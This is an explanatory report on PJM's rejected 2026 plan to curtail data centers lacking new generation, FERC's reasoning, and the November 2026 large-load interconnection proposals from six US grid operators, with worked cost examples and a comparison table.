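### From the January decision to the August filing

PJM's board chose the basic approach on 16 January 2026, a month after the first auction in which PJM failed to buy enough capacity. In its *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), the board declined to restrict new data centers or make them wait in a queue. It encouraged loads of 50 MW or more, and their suppliers, to bring new generation, and promised a faster connection process for the new plants. Large loads without enough new generation could still connect, under an arrangement called "connect and manage".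 In an emergency, they would have to cut their demand before PJM called on the customers it pays to cut theirs.

Those paid customers are often factories and other businesses that expect to cut back only rarely. If data centers made shortages common, PJM would call on these businesses much more often, and many might leave the program. The board wanted to avoid that, and it expected data centers to switch to backup generators or reduce their demand for a limited number of hours a year.

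The board based "connect and manage" on proposals from consumer advocates and from a group of state legislators and the Natural Resources Defense Council. It also acknowledged that PJM "does not have authority to direct individual retail loads to curtail demand". PJM would set the amount of the cut, and utilities would choose which customers to curtail.

PJM filed the plan on 13 August under a new name, "interim resource adequacy service". By then it had reversed its position on the capacity auctions. In January, its board had wanted to keep counting data centers that brought no new generation in the demand that the auctions must meet. The board reasoned that the region was so short of capacity that the price would stay at the cap even if these data centers were excluded. PJM would still buy all the capacity on offer, and existing customers would have to pay the data centers' share.

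In August, PJM proposed to leave these data centers out of its capacity auctions, starting with the auction for the year that begins in June 2029. It cited principles that the White House's energy council and 13 governors had issued in January, and said the change would protect households from higher capacity prices. The change could do that if PJM left out enough demand to end the shortage in the auction. In July 2026, that would have meant leaving out several thousand megawatts. If PJM leaves out less than it needs to end the shortage, the board's original objection still holds.

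### Who would lose power, and on whose orders

The rules in the August filing, PJM (2026), covered large loads that started up after 1 June 2027. Affiliated buildings within a mile of each other counted as one site, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by dividing a campus into 40 MW pieces. The plan exempted areas where utilities arrange their own capacity outside PJM's auctions.

PJM could order these cuts only in a year for which its auctions had bought too little capacity. Even then, dispatchers had to expect a shortage of reserves, or a breach of the limits that prevent cascading outages. A cut would have worked like this:

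1. Before the year began, PJM would calculate how many megawatts of new large load in each utility's area lacked matching new capacity.
2. In an emergency, PJM's dispatchers would order the utility to reduce demand by up to that amount.
3. The utility would decide which customers to cut, under a plan its state had approved.
4. If the region was still short, PJM would call on its paid customers and then take its remaining emergency steps.

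According to a PJM fact sheet, data centers might receive a credit for cutting their demand, and states and utilities would decide how to share the cost among customers in the affected areas.

In the third step, a state could spare a data center and curtail other customers instead. PJM hoped states would curtail the data centers first, and it planned a registry of large loads to help them identify those without enough new capacity. A June version of PJM's *CIFP Connect & Manage* (2026) described the registry as public, but the August filing applied PJM's confidentiality rules to it, which would have made it harder for outsiders to check which data centers had brought their own supply.

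A data center could avoid curtailment by arranging for new capacity at least equal to its peak demand. PJM would count each plant at the reduced rating it uses in its auctions. Suppose PJM credited a new gas plant with 75 percent of its full output and a solar farm with 10 percent. A 300 MW data center would then need a 400 MW gas plant or 3,000 MW of solar. If it brought only 200 MW of credited capacity, the remaining 100 MW of its demand could be curtailed. Storage could also count as new capacity, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*.

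The capacity had to be new, and its owner had to sell it in a PJM auction. The data center would be protected only from the year that auction covered. A developer whose plant was three years late could face curtailment for three more years. PJM would also credit capacity that it bought in its emergency purchase and allocated to large loads.

PJM's proposed cap on accepted offers in the purchase, $555 per MW per day according to T&D World, gives some idea of the cost. At that price, 300 MW of capacity would cost about $61 million a year. A data center of that size costs billions to build, so its owner would probably pay to avoid interruptions. The owner would have more trouble finding a developer with a turbine and a grid connection who could deliver a new plant in time.

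### The market monitor's stricter alternative

During the talks that led to the January decision, PJM's independent market monitor proposed a queue that would keep large loads such as new data centers from starting up until enough transmission and generating capacity was available. On 25 November 2025, the monitor asked FERC to confirm that PJM could already delay or refuse large loads under its existing rules, RTO Insider reported.

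Under the monitor's approach, a data center couldn't open until there was new supply, which would prevent a shortage rather than manage one as PJM's plan would. The data center's owner would have a strong reason to pay for a power plant, and PJM wouldn't have to trust the site to cut its demand at short notice. Existing customers would be better protected from higher capacity prices, because PJM wouldn't have to buy scarce capacity for the new load. According to Energy Central's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Faces Increased Scrutiny* (2026), the monitor argued that PJM's reluctance to use its authority forced everyone else to invent workarounds.

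The main drawback is that a finished data center might wait years for a power plant, even though the region has spare capacity in most hours. According to Particle.news' *PJM and Data Center Groups Ask FERC To Toss Market Monitor's Large-Load Case*, the Data Center Coalition and a group of power plant owners asked FERC to dismiss the complaint. Both had a financial interest, since data center developers want to open sooner and owners of existing plants earn more when capacity is scarce. PJM also opposed the complaint, calling it an attempt to limit the options under discussion.

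FERC denied the complaint on 23 March 2026 without deciding whether PJM had the authority. Chairman Laura Swett wrote that FERC "does not issue advisory opinions" without a concrete tariff proposal or an existing practice to review. In August, PJM filed a concrete proposal that was milder than the monitor's, but FERC rejected most of it. The monitor's proposed queue now looks harder to defend, because refusing to connect a retail customer would intrude on state authority more directly than curtailing one.

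Data center companies were more open to bringing their own supply when the choice was voluntary. The governors of Pennsylvania, Virginia, New Jersey and Maryland had drawn up a proposal with the Data Center Coalition and the utilities Exelon and PPL to encourage this. Data center representatives also told PJM they needed to know the curtailment rules before finishing contracts for new plants, and PJM cited this in arguing for quick approval.

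### FERC's two objections

FERC ruled on 9 October, three days before the date PJM had requested for the plan to take effect. The commissioners wrote that federal law "leaves to the states alone" the regulation of any sale other than a wholesale one, most notably retail sales. *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), from the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes the passage from The Hill's report.

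That wording closely follows *FERC v. EPSA*, a 2016 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a FERC rule on paying customers who cut their demand. The Court held that the rule governed wholesale markets, even though it affected what retail customers did. It also noted that states could stop their customers from taking part. PJM's plan let states choose which customers would have their power cut, but utilities could not refuse PJM's order.

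FERC has a good argument that PJM was regulating retail customers indirectly. PJM defined a new large load as "end-use customer load" and made that customer's priority for power in an emergency depend on whether somebody had built a new power plant for it. States regulate both retail service and power plants. A state might want a data center to have the same service as a steel mill, perhaps because the data center already pays for reliable supply under its retail contract. Under PJM's plan, the state could provide that service only by cutting power to other customers.

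PJM can answer that grid operators already order utilities to cut a set number of megawatts in the worst emergencies, and that utilities already choose which customers to cut. The new plan mainly changed how PJM divided the cuts among utilities and how early the cuts came. PJM called this division of work "cooperative federalism". It argued that the plan regulated transmission and wholesale supply, left retail decisions to the states, and offered help with model retail tariffs that states could ignore.

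PJM also relied on FERC's June approval of SPP's curtailable service for large loads. The comparison helps PJM because FERC accepted that an operator may link curtailment to missing generation. But SPP customers request the curtailable service to connect sooner, while PJM would have imposed curtailment on every new large load without matching capacity, including those that did not need to connect early.

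The discrimination objection comes from the rule that grid operators must treat similar customers alike unless they have a good reason not to. If two identical 300 MW data centers open on the same street, one in May 2027 and the other in July 2027, and neither brings a power plant, each would add 300 MW to a shortage on a hot afternoon in 2028, but only the second would count toward the cut. PJM's plan would also treat a data center that signs a long contract with an existing plant as if it had brought no power.

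PJM argued that new large loads are a separate class because their growth is the main cause of the shortage, and that they can avoid curtailment by bringing new capacity. Its point about cost is fair, since existing customers had enough plants before the new demand arrived. Applying the rule to older data centers would also break promises already made to them. Any such rule needs a starting date, and some customers will always fall just before or after it.

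PJM's argument on discrimination seems stronger than its argument on state authority. It could use evidence about what caused the shortage to defend the starting date, but evidence could not give it power over retail service. The plan was probably closer to being lawful than FERC's rejection suggests, because it left states the final choice of which customers to curtail.

To avoid a delay, PJM had agreed in advance to let FERC change or remove parts of the plan. FERC kept only two small pieces, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026), and rejected the interim service and the rules on bringing new capacity. The two pieces it kept are probably the registry and the definition of a large load, since PJM had told FERC the registry could stand alone, and the registry is a database that doesn't affect who loses power. PJM's proposal to leave some data centers out of its auctions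 depended on the rejected rules for counting new capacity.

PJM can still file a different plan under section 205. To get past FERC's objections, it would probably have to make curtailment a condition of a transmission service that the customer's utility chooses, or base curtailment on rules the states have already adopted. In mid-November PJM instead proposed, in the show cause case, a single one-year review of large loads and power plants (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

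### The Energy Department's filing on generation costs

Just before the ruling, the Energy Department had intervened with a filing at FERC, a step Howland (2026) called rare in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. The Department wanted a way "to continuously track whether a project enters into service" or is delayed, reduced or canceled. It said such tracking could help charge the cost of new generation to the customers responsible for it.

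When FERC approved only part of PJM's emergency purchase in late September, it had raised similar concerns about who would pay. Suppose PJM signs a 15-year contract for 500 MW of new capacity at $59 million a year because a utility forecast one large data center, and the developer cancels after two years. PJM can keep charging that utility for the capacity if it has tracked the project. Otherwise, the remaining 13 years of payments, about $770 million, may be added to the general charges that every customer in the region pays.

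But PJM can charge only the utility or other supplier, so the Department's idea also needs strong retail contracts, with collateral that covers power supply as well as transmission.

### Flexible data centers after the ruling

Flexible data centers can ease the shortage of power plants only if the grid operator can cut their power when generation is short, not just when a line is overloaded. In the areas it covered, PJM's plan would have allowed this for every new large load without matching capacity.

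PJM still has the non-firm services that FERC approved in June for data centers beside power plants, and it can also curtail data centers using them when generation is short. But data centers choose whether to use these services. Developers waiting for a new power line have a good reason to, because their data centers can open sooner, while those whose sites already have enough transmission have little reason to give up firm service.

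Even if FERC had approved it, the plan would have taken time to help. PJM expects data centers to add 30,000 MW to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030. If that growth is even, about 5,000 MW would arrive in the year after June 2027. PJM would have 5,000 MW to cut by the summer of 2028 only if none of those data centers brought matching capacity. PJM was 6,831 MW short of its target for that year. The plan would have reduced the risk to households but not removed it, and it exempted existing data centers.

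The Hill reported that the ruling leaves curtailment of data centers largely to the states. A state can require its utilities to cut power to data centers first, and Virginia's commission had announced workshops on how to reduce load. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM's plan was meant to encourage states to revise their procedures for reducing load. But a state's rules apply only to customers in that state, while a shortage of generation affects the whole region.

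Suppose a region of two equal-sized states is 2,000 MW short. The first state has 2,000 MW of new data centers without matching capacity, and the second has none. Under PJM's plan, utilities in the first state would have had to cut the full 2,000 MW, probably from the data centers, and nobody in the second state would have lost power. If the operator instead divides the cut in proportion to demand, each state must cut 1,000 MW. The first state can take its share from the data centers, but the second must cut power to households and businesses that had nothing to do with the shortage, whatever rules it adopts.

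This is the best practical argument for a regional plan, and it resembles Maryland's complaint about paying for transmission lines to Virginia. FERC clearly has authority over the transmission charges in Maryland's case, but its October ruling leaves it much less clear how a grid operator can assign a power shortage to the customers who caused it.

The ruling also means that, unless a state requires new power plants, data center developers have less reason to pay for them, because the threat of curtailment is gone. By July, 38 data center companies had joined an expanded version of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their own demand. PJM had presented its plan as consistent with that promise, which remains voluntary.

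## November 2026: the rules the grid operators proposed

Between 13 and 19 November 2026, all six grid operators filed new rules for connecting data centers and other large loads. None chose to defend its existing tariff. The proposals differ most on power supply. New England's operator would guarantee service to a new data center only after somebody had arranged new generating capacity for it. PJM would study power plants and data centers together to try to connect both sooner, but would not require data centers to provide power plants. FERC had not ruled on any of the proposals by early December.

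### Who filed, and when

ISO-NE, the New England operator, filed on 13 November. PJM, MISO and the operators for New York and California followed on 16 November, the deadline FERC had set when it paused their cases in August. Patel counted these five on 19 November. SPP had until 20 November and filed in three parts on 18 and 19 November, according to *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed writes for investors and uses the filings to promote shares in GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and grid equipment, so his conclusions warrant some caution. His comparison of the operators' terms draws on an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

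All six grid operators filed under section 205, as FERC had encouraged. The law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that they could set their own definitions of a large load if they could show that the definitions were reasonable in context.

### PJM's one-year review

PJM currently has no queue for large loads. Utilities and other suppliers report expected data centers to PJM for its demand forecast, and PJM studies new power plants in a separate process. In September 2026, 12 utilities presented their requests for the next forecast, according to *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026), an article on PJM's own news site, PJM Inside Lines.

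PJM now wants a single review for new power plants and for large loads that need transmission service. It calls the process Fast Energization and expects it to take one year instead of two. From the description in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), it would work roughly like this:

1. PJM screens the applications in quick rounds of analysis, which give developers and customers an early idea of the likely results.
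2. Those who want to continue meet readiness and financial requirements, which are stricter than today's and come earlier.
3. PJM studies the remaining plants and large loads together.
4. States and utilities get information on the cost of the transmission improvements that data centers need.

PJM would keep its "first-ready, first-served" principle, which favors projects that can show they are ready to build over those that merely applied early.

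PJM's one year is about four times as long as the 90-day upper end of the range FERC suggested in June. The two figures are not quite comparable, because FERC's covers only the study of a large load, while PJM's also covers power plants. But FERC asked for a fast study of each large load, and it will have to decide whether a joint study is worth about nine more months.

The change is an improvement for power plants if PJM can keep to its schedule. Whether it helps a data center depends on the utility. A developer now waiting for several separate studies could save time, but one whose utility can finish the work in six months could lose time if it had to join PJM's yearly review instead.

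Studying projects together also makes them depend on each other. Suppose a 300 MW data center and a 400 MW gas plant apply to connect at neighboring substations. With the plant running, the existing lines can serve the data center. If the plant's developer drops out, the data center has to import all 300 MW and may need a new $80 million line. The engineers have to repeat part of the study, and the results for other projects in the group may change as well.

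This could happen often, given how many proposed power plants developers have withdrawn in the past. Earlier financial requirements should remove many weak projects before the main study begins, but some risk will remain because a developer who can't get a turbine may withdraw even if it means losing a large deposit.

PJM acknowledged that neither power plants nor transmission lines are coming online fast enough to meet demand, and that its planners can influence only how quickly they study new projects. If 10,000 MW of data centers and 4,000 MW of dependable power plants came through the same review, the shortage of plants would still get worse. PJM's summary includes no requirement for data centers to bring their own supply, and FERC's October ruling against its curtailment plan made it harder for PJM to impose one.

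### Five minutes to cut demand

As FERC suggested in June, PJM now proposes to open its three new transmission services to any qualifying large load, not only data centers beside power plants.

In return, customers using these services would have to cut their demand within five minutes of PJM's order, according to Gayed. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days if a customer missed one order and end it if the customer missed a second.

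A five-minute response is fast enough to help when a power line fails, but a data center that first has to move computing jobs to another region may take longer.

These penalties are much stronger than the voluntary promises PJM's market monitor dismissed in 2025, and might be too strong for some lenders. If PJM orders 20 cuts a year and the data center's equipment works 99 percent of the time, with independent failures, the data center has an 18 percent chance of missing at least one order in a year and about a one in four chance of missing two or more within five years. During a suspension, a 300 MW site that normally runs at full power would need to find 864,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) elsewhere or shut down. Developers will therefore want to know how long a first miss counts against them.

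PJM also proposed a 50 MW limit on "netting", the practice of subtracting a customer's own generation from its demand. With full netting, a 300 MW data center with a 300 MW plant on site can appear to need nothing from the grid, although it will need grid power when the plant breaks down. Under the proposed limit, PJM would count at least 250 MW of the data center's demand. FERC had found PJM's old netting rules unlawful in December 2025.

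In a separate filing, PJM proposed that data centers stay connected during brief voltage and frequency disturbances instead of switching to backup power. A data center's controls would have to keep the site on the grid through a disturbance lasting a fraction of a second, but reduce its draw within minutes when PJM orders a cut.

### New England ties firm service to new capacity

ISO-NE filed jointly with the region's transmission owners and the New England Power Pool, the association of companies that take part in its market. Their agreement should leave FERC with fewer disputes to settle.

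ISO New England's proposal covers commercial and industrial customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site, connected at more than 60 kilovolts, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). FERC had suggested a threshold of more than 69 kilovolts, which would leave out a site connected at exactly 69. ISO New England would count the site's whole demand and would not allow netting.

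Under ISO-NE's proposal, an applicant would pay a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 and a study deposit of $150,000. ISO-NE would finish the study in 90 days, within FERC's suggested range, unless the project needed a group study or a detailed simulation of very fast electrical disturbances. Data centers are among the customers most likely to need that simulation, because their power equipment can react within a fraction of a second, so many of their studies could take longer than 90 days.

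ISO-NE would offer three services:

- Firm service begins only when all the network upgrades are complete and the customer has designated new capacity to meet its needs.
- Interim service lasts for up to seven years or until the upgrades are in service, whichever is longer.
- Non-firm contract demand service is for customers that accept curtailment.

Loads on the interim and non-firm services would have to cut some or all of their draw when the local price of power rose above $250 per MWh. Headwaters Wire reports that the price now exceeds that level in only about 1 percent of hours, or roughly 88 hours a year. ISO-NE would also exclude these loads when calculating how much capacity its market must buy.

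ISO-NE's July report already included the requirement for new capacity. ISO-NE has now made it a condition of firm transmission service, which is probably easier to defend legally than PJM's rejected plan. PJM would have ordered utilities to cut demand by an amount based on which retail customers lacked new capacity. ISO-NE would let the customer choose between firm service with a supply requirement and curtailable service without one. FERC's standard transmission tariff already expects utilities to designate the power sources behind firm network service.

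But those sources don't usually have to be new. FERC could still ask why a data center can't sign a contract with an existing plant, when a neighboring 40 MW factory gets firm service without any new capacity. ISO-NE's best answer is that an existing plant already serves other customers, who would then need a replacement. The region will keep discussing the requirement in 2027, and ISO-NE wants the new application and study process to start on 1 June of that year.

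### MISO charges more to apply

MISO spread its changes over several filings. In one, it defined a large load as anything above 50 MW, and a "computational load" as a large load with at least 25 MW of demand from information technology equipment, according to *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026). The distinction lets MISO apply some reliability rules to data centers only. A 100 MW data center would normally meet both definitions, while a 100 MW steel mill would be only a large load.

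MISO then proposed a 120-day joint study for loads above 200 MW and new power plants in the same local resource zone, which is generally a single state (Howland, 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). This could help many more projects than MISO's August proposal, which required the plant and the data center to share a substation. But a plant that serves a data center from the other side of a state needs spare capacity on the lines between them, so the engineers have more to check.

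MISO's study would take a month longer than FERC's upper limit for studying a load alone, and about a third as long as PJM's review. But PJM's review covers all the plants and large loads in a group, while MISO's study covers large loads paired with new generation in one zone.

In November, MISO proposed charging a nonrefundable application fee of $250,000 and requiring customers to pay for upgrades even if they never build the site, according to Gayed. A developer that applied for the same data center at four sites in MISO would lose $1 million in fees, compared with $200,000 in New England. Either sum is small for a project that costs billions. The requirement to pay for upgrades should discourage speculative projects much more, because one new line can cost hundreds of times as much as the fee.

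The obligation also protects other customers if a developer cancels after the transmission owner has built a line, as long as the developer has posted enough security.

### SPP limits the region's share of upgrade costs

SPP already had FERC's approval for its study process and its curtailable service, so the costs of upgrades were its main unfinished subject.

SPP now proposes to limit regional funding of upgrades to $500,000 per MW of load or $25 million, whichever is less, according to Gayed. The limit is therefore $25 million for any load above 50 MW. If a 300 MW data center needed $200 million of upgrades, the whole region would pay at most $25 million, and the data center, its utility or other customers nearby would have to pay the rest.

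The cap would limit what Kansas customers pay for regional lines built for data centers that never open, a cost the state's commission had complained about. It would also spread the rest of the cost over a smaller area, so households near the data center would need a strong retail contract even more.

### New York and California

New York's operator would curtail non-firm loads when prices passed $200 per MWh. It has deferred until a separate filing in 2027 deciding whether large loads must cover the supply shortages they cause.

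California's operator filed its own tariff changes in docket ER27-532. Gayed lists explicit price triggers for four of the six regions, all but California and PJM. California can rely on its state commission's purchase orders for new capacity.

PJM proposed to rebuild its whole study process. Howland reported that the other operators had focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency.

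### How a price trigger works

The price of wholesale power varies by location and through the day. It rises when the region has to use more expensive plants and in areas where power lines are full. A price trigger can therefore cut a data center's power during a generation shortage as well as when a line is overloaded, unlike contracts that allow curtailment only when lines are constrained.

A trigger can also hold down prices for other customers. Suppose that on a cold evening New England has 20,000 MW of plants available at $250 per MWh or less, and the next plant costs $400. Other customers need 19,900 MW and a data center wants 300 MW. If the data center has firm service, the operator must use the $400 plant, which raises the price to $400 for everyone. If it has non-firm service, the operator cuts it to 100 MW and the price stays at $250. Other customers would save almost $3 million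 in that hour if they bought all their power at the hourly price, but the actual saving would be smaller because utilities buy much of their power in advance.

This would help with wholesale prices, which FERC's June proposals barely addressed. But a trigger has no effect on prices below its limit, and it doesn't apply to data centers with firm service.

Gayed gives triggers of $25 per MWh for SPP, $100 for MISO, $200 for New York and $250 for New England. They are hard to compare because ordinary prices differ between regions. In SPP, $25 is close to the average wholesale price in recent years. If SPP applied the trigger to the full market price, a data center could lose its non-firm supply for a large part of the year. Such a service might suit a site with its own power plant but would be of little use to one that depends on the grid. The trigger would make more sense if it applied only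 to the part of the price caused by crowded lines.

One advantage of the New England trigger is that a lender can look up how often prices have exceeded $250. Past prices are an imperfect guide, especially if several large data centers open in the region and push prices above $250 more often.

### The main terms compared

The table includes earlier rules and proposals that are part of an operator's approach. PJM's threshold comes from its August plan, and SPP's threshold, study time and fees are already in use.

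| | PJM | New England | MISO | SPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in November | 16 Nov., ER27-531 | 13 Nov., ER27-484 | 16 Nov., ER27-526 | 18–19 Nov., ER27-559, -577 and -578 |
| Large load | 50 MW or more | 50 MW or more, above 60 kilovolts | Above 50 MW | 50 MW or more, or 10 MW at lower voltages |
| Study time | One year, together with power plants | 90 days, longer for complex cases | 120 days for loads above 200 MW with new plants | 90 days |
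| Cost of applying | Stricter and earlier financial requirements | $50,000 fee, $150,000 deposit | $250,000 fee | $10,000 fee, $100,000 deposit |
| Cuts to flexible loads | Within five minutes of an order | When local price exceeds $250 per MWh | At $100 per MWh | At $25 per MWh |
| New capacity | No requirement in PJM's summary | Required for firm service | Optional, with a faster joint study | Power source needed for firm service |
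| Main cost protection | Cost data that states can use to bill data centers | Flexible loads left out of the capacity requirement | Payment for upgrades even if the site is never built | Regional funding limited to $25 million or less |

PJM's approach to upgrade costs relies heavily on the states. They would get clearer information on the improvements data centers require, which they could use to bill the data centers. But Maryland's commission still could not bill a data center in Virginia, so the approach is unlikely to satisfy the five state advocates who objected to FERC's order in July.

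### A 300 MW data center in New England and in PJM

Suppose a developer plans the same 300 MW data center in both regions. It applies in June 2027, starts building when it has the study results, and needs 18 months to finish. At each site, full service requires a new power line that takes four years to build. The developer has no power plant. Suppose also that FERC approves both proposals as filed and that PJM's first review starts in June 2027.

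In New England, the developer pays $200,000 to apply and gets the study results around the end of August if the project needs no special simulation. The data center opens in early 2029 on interim service. If prices follow the current pattern, it must draw less power from the grid for about 88 hours a year. Replacing its full supply in those hours takes 26,400 MWh, which would cost about $10.6 million a year from backup generators that cost $400 per MWh to run.

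Those 88 hours may not be spread evenly. New England's highest prices often come in cold spells, when homes and power plants compete for gas. The data center could lose grid power for much of the day, several days in a row, so four-hour batteries would not be enough. It would need computing work that can wait, or generators with enough fuel and the permits to run that long.

The new line is ready in the autumn of 2031, but the data center still can't get firm service because it has not brought any new capacity. It can stay on interim service until about 2036, if the seven years start when it opens. The developer therefore has a strong reason to pay for a power plant, and several years to do it.

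In PJM, the study results arrive in June 2028 and the data center opens at the end of 2029, about nine months later than in New England. It can also start on interim service if it can respond within five minutes. It pays no capacity charge while on interim service, but its lender has no price limit to use in estimating how many times its power will be cut.

The line is finished in the summer of 2032. Under the terms FERC set in June, the interim service then automatically becomes ordinary firm service, even if nobody has built a power plant for the data center. At the price in PJM's July auction, 300 MW of capacity costs about $36 million a year. The data center's supplier pays that charge and would normally pass it on.

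Other customers face different risks in the two regions. In New England, they do not have to buy capacity for the data center while it is on interim service, and it uses less power when prices are highest. They may still pay somewhat more for energy in the other 99 percent of hours. In PJM, the extra 300 MW enters the region's capacity requirement when the service becomes firm. If power plants are plentiful by then, this may cause little trouble. If they are still scarce, the data center either raises the capacity price for everyone or, when the price is already at its cap, adds to the shortfall. In an emergency, PJM would cut the data center's firm supply only when it also cut supply to other firm customers.

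The developer might reasonably prefer PJM despite the later opening, because there it can get permanent firm service without finding a turbine. New England's terms are better for households. How well they protect households depends on whether the data center cuts its demand on time and whether ISO-NE keeps the capacity requirement strict when it writes the details in 2027.

### Early reactions

The strongest public criticism came from large electricity customers. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026), the Corporate Energy Buyers Association's director of transmission policy, called PJM's proposal a "mega queue" that would "inject chaos", and argued that it would slow both new power plants and customer connections across the region. Corporate energy buyers had supported PJM's request for more time in August, so PJM can't dismiss the criticism as opposition to any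 reform.

The criticism is more convincing for data centers than for power plants. PJM has no queue for large loads now, and a yearly review could delay customers whose utilities work quickly. For power plants, PJM promises to halve the wait, and Miller could be right only if repeat work in the joint studies, or disruption from changing the process, canceled out the time saved. That is possible, given how often developers withdraw. PJM could reduce the risk by letting simple projects leave the group early.

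Gayed, by contrast, welcomed the six filings, concluding that they would price speculative projects out of the queues. The obligation to pay for upgrades in MISO's filing is more likely to do this than the application fees are. Gayed also expected the rules to help makers of turbines and grid equipment, which is part of the article's case for the shares it promotes.

Consumer advocates were more concerned about PJM's next capacity auction, planned for December. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that state advocates and the market monitor wanted PJM to delay it until data centers were removed from the demand forecast. They said going ahead would threaten reliability and could needlessly cost consumers billions of dollars.

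They had good reason to worry about the cost, but data centers left out of the forecast still use power. If those data centers keep firm service, the region will have bought too little capacity for the hours of highest demand. ISO-NE's proposal avoids this shortfall by leaving flexible loads out of the capacity requirement and cutting their power when prices are high. PJM tried to combine exclusion with curtailment in August, but FERC's October ruling removed the curtailment. A delay would help most if PJM used the time to find a replacement for it.

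### Comments and deadlines

The formal record was still open in early December, so utilities, states and consumer groups could still file comments to influence FERC's decisions. Under the August schedule, comments were due around mid-December. RMI, an energy research group, gave 15 December as the latest date, while FERC gave 16 December in its orders for PJM and New York.

PJM asked for a longer comment period of 60 days, which would run to 15 January 2027, so that others could study the proposal and PJM could keep discussing it with them. It said these talks might lead to further improvements, so the rules FERC finally considers may differ from those PJM filed in November.

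Section 205 normally gives FERC 60 days to act before a proposed rule takes effect, although an operator can ask for a later date. FERC can restart the clock by telling an operator that its filing is incomplete. PJM requested a decision within 120 days, by about 16 March 2027. In the meantime, FERC can keep the cases it opened in June on hold and return to them if it rejects an operator's proposal.
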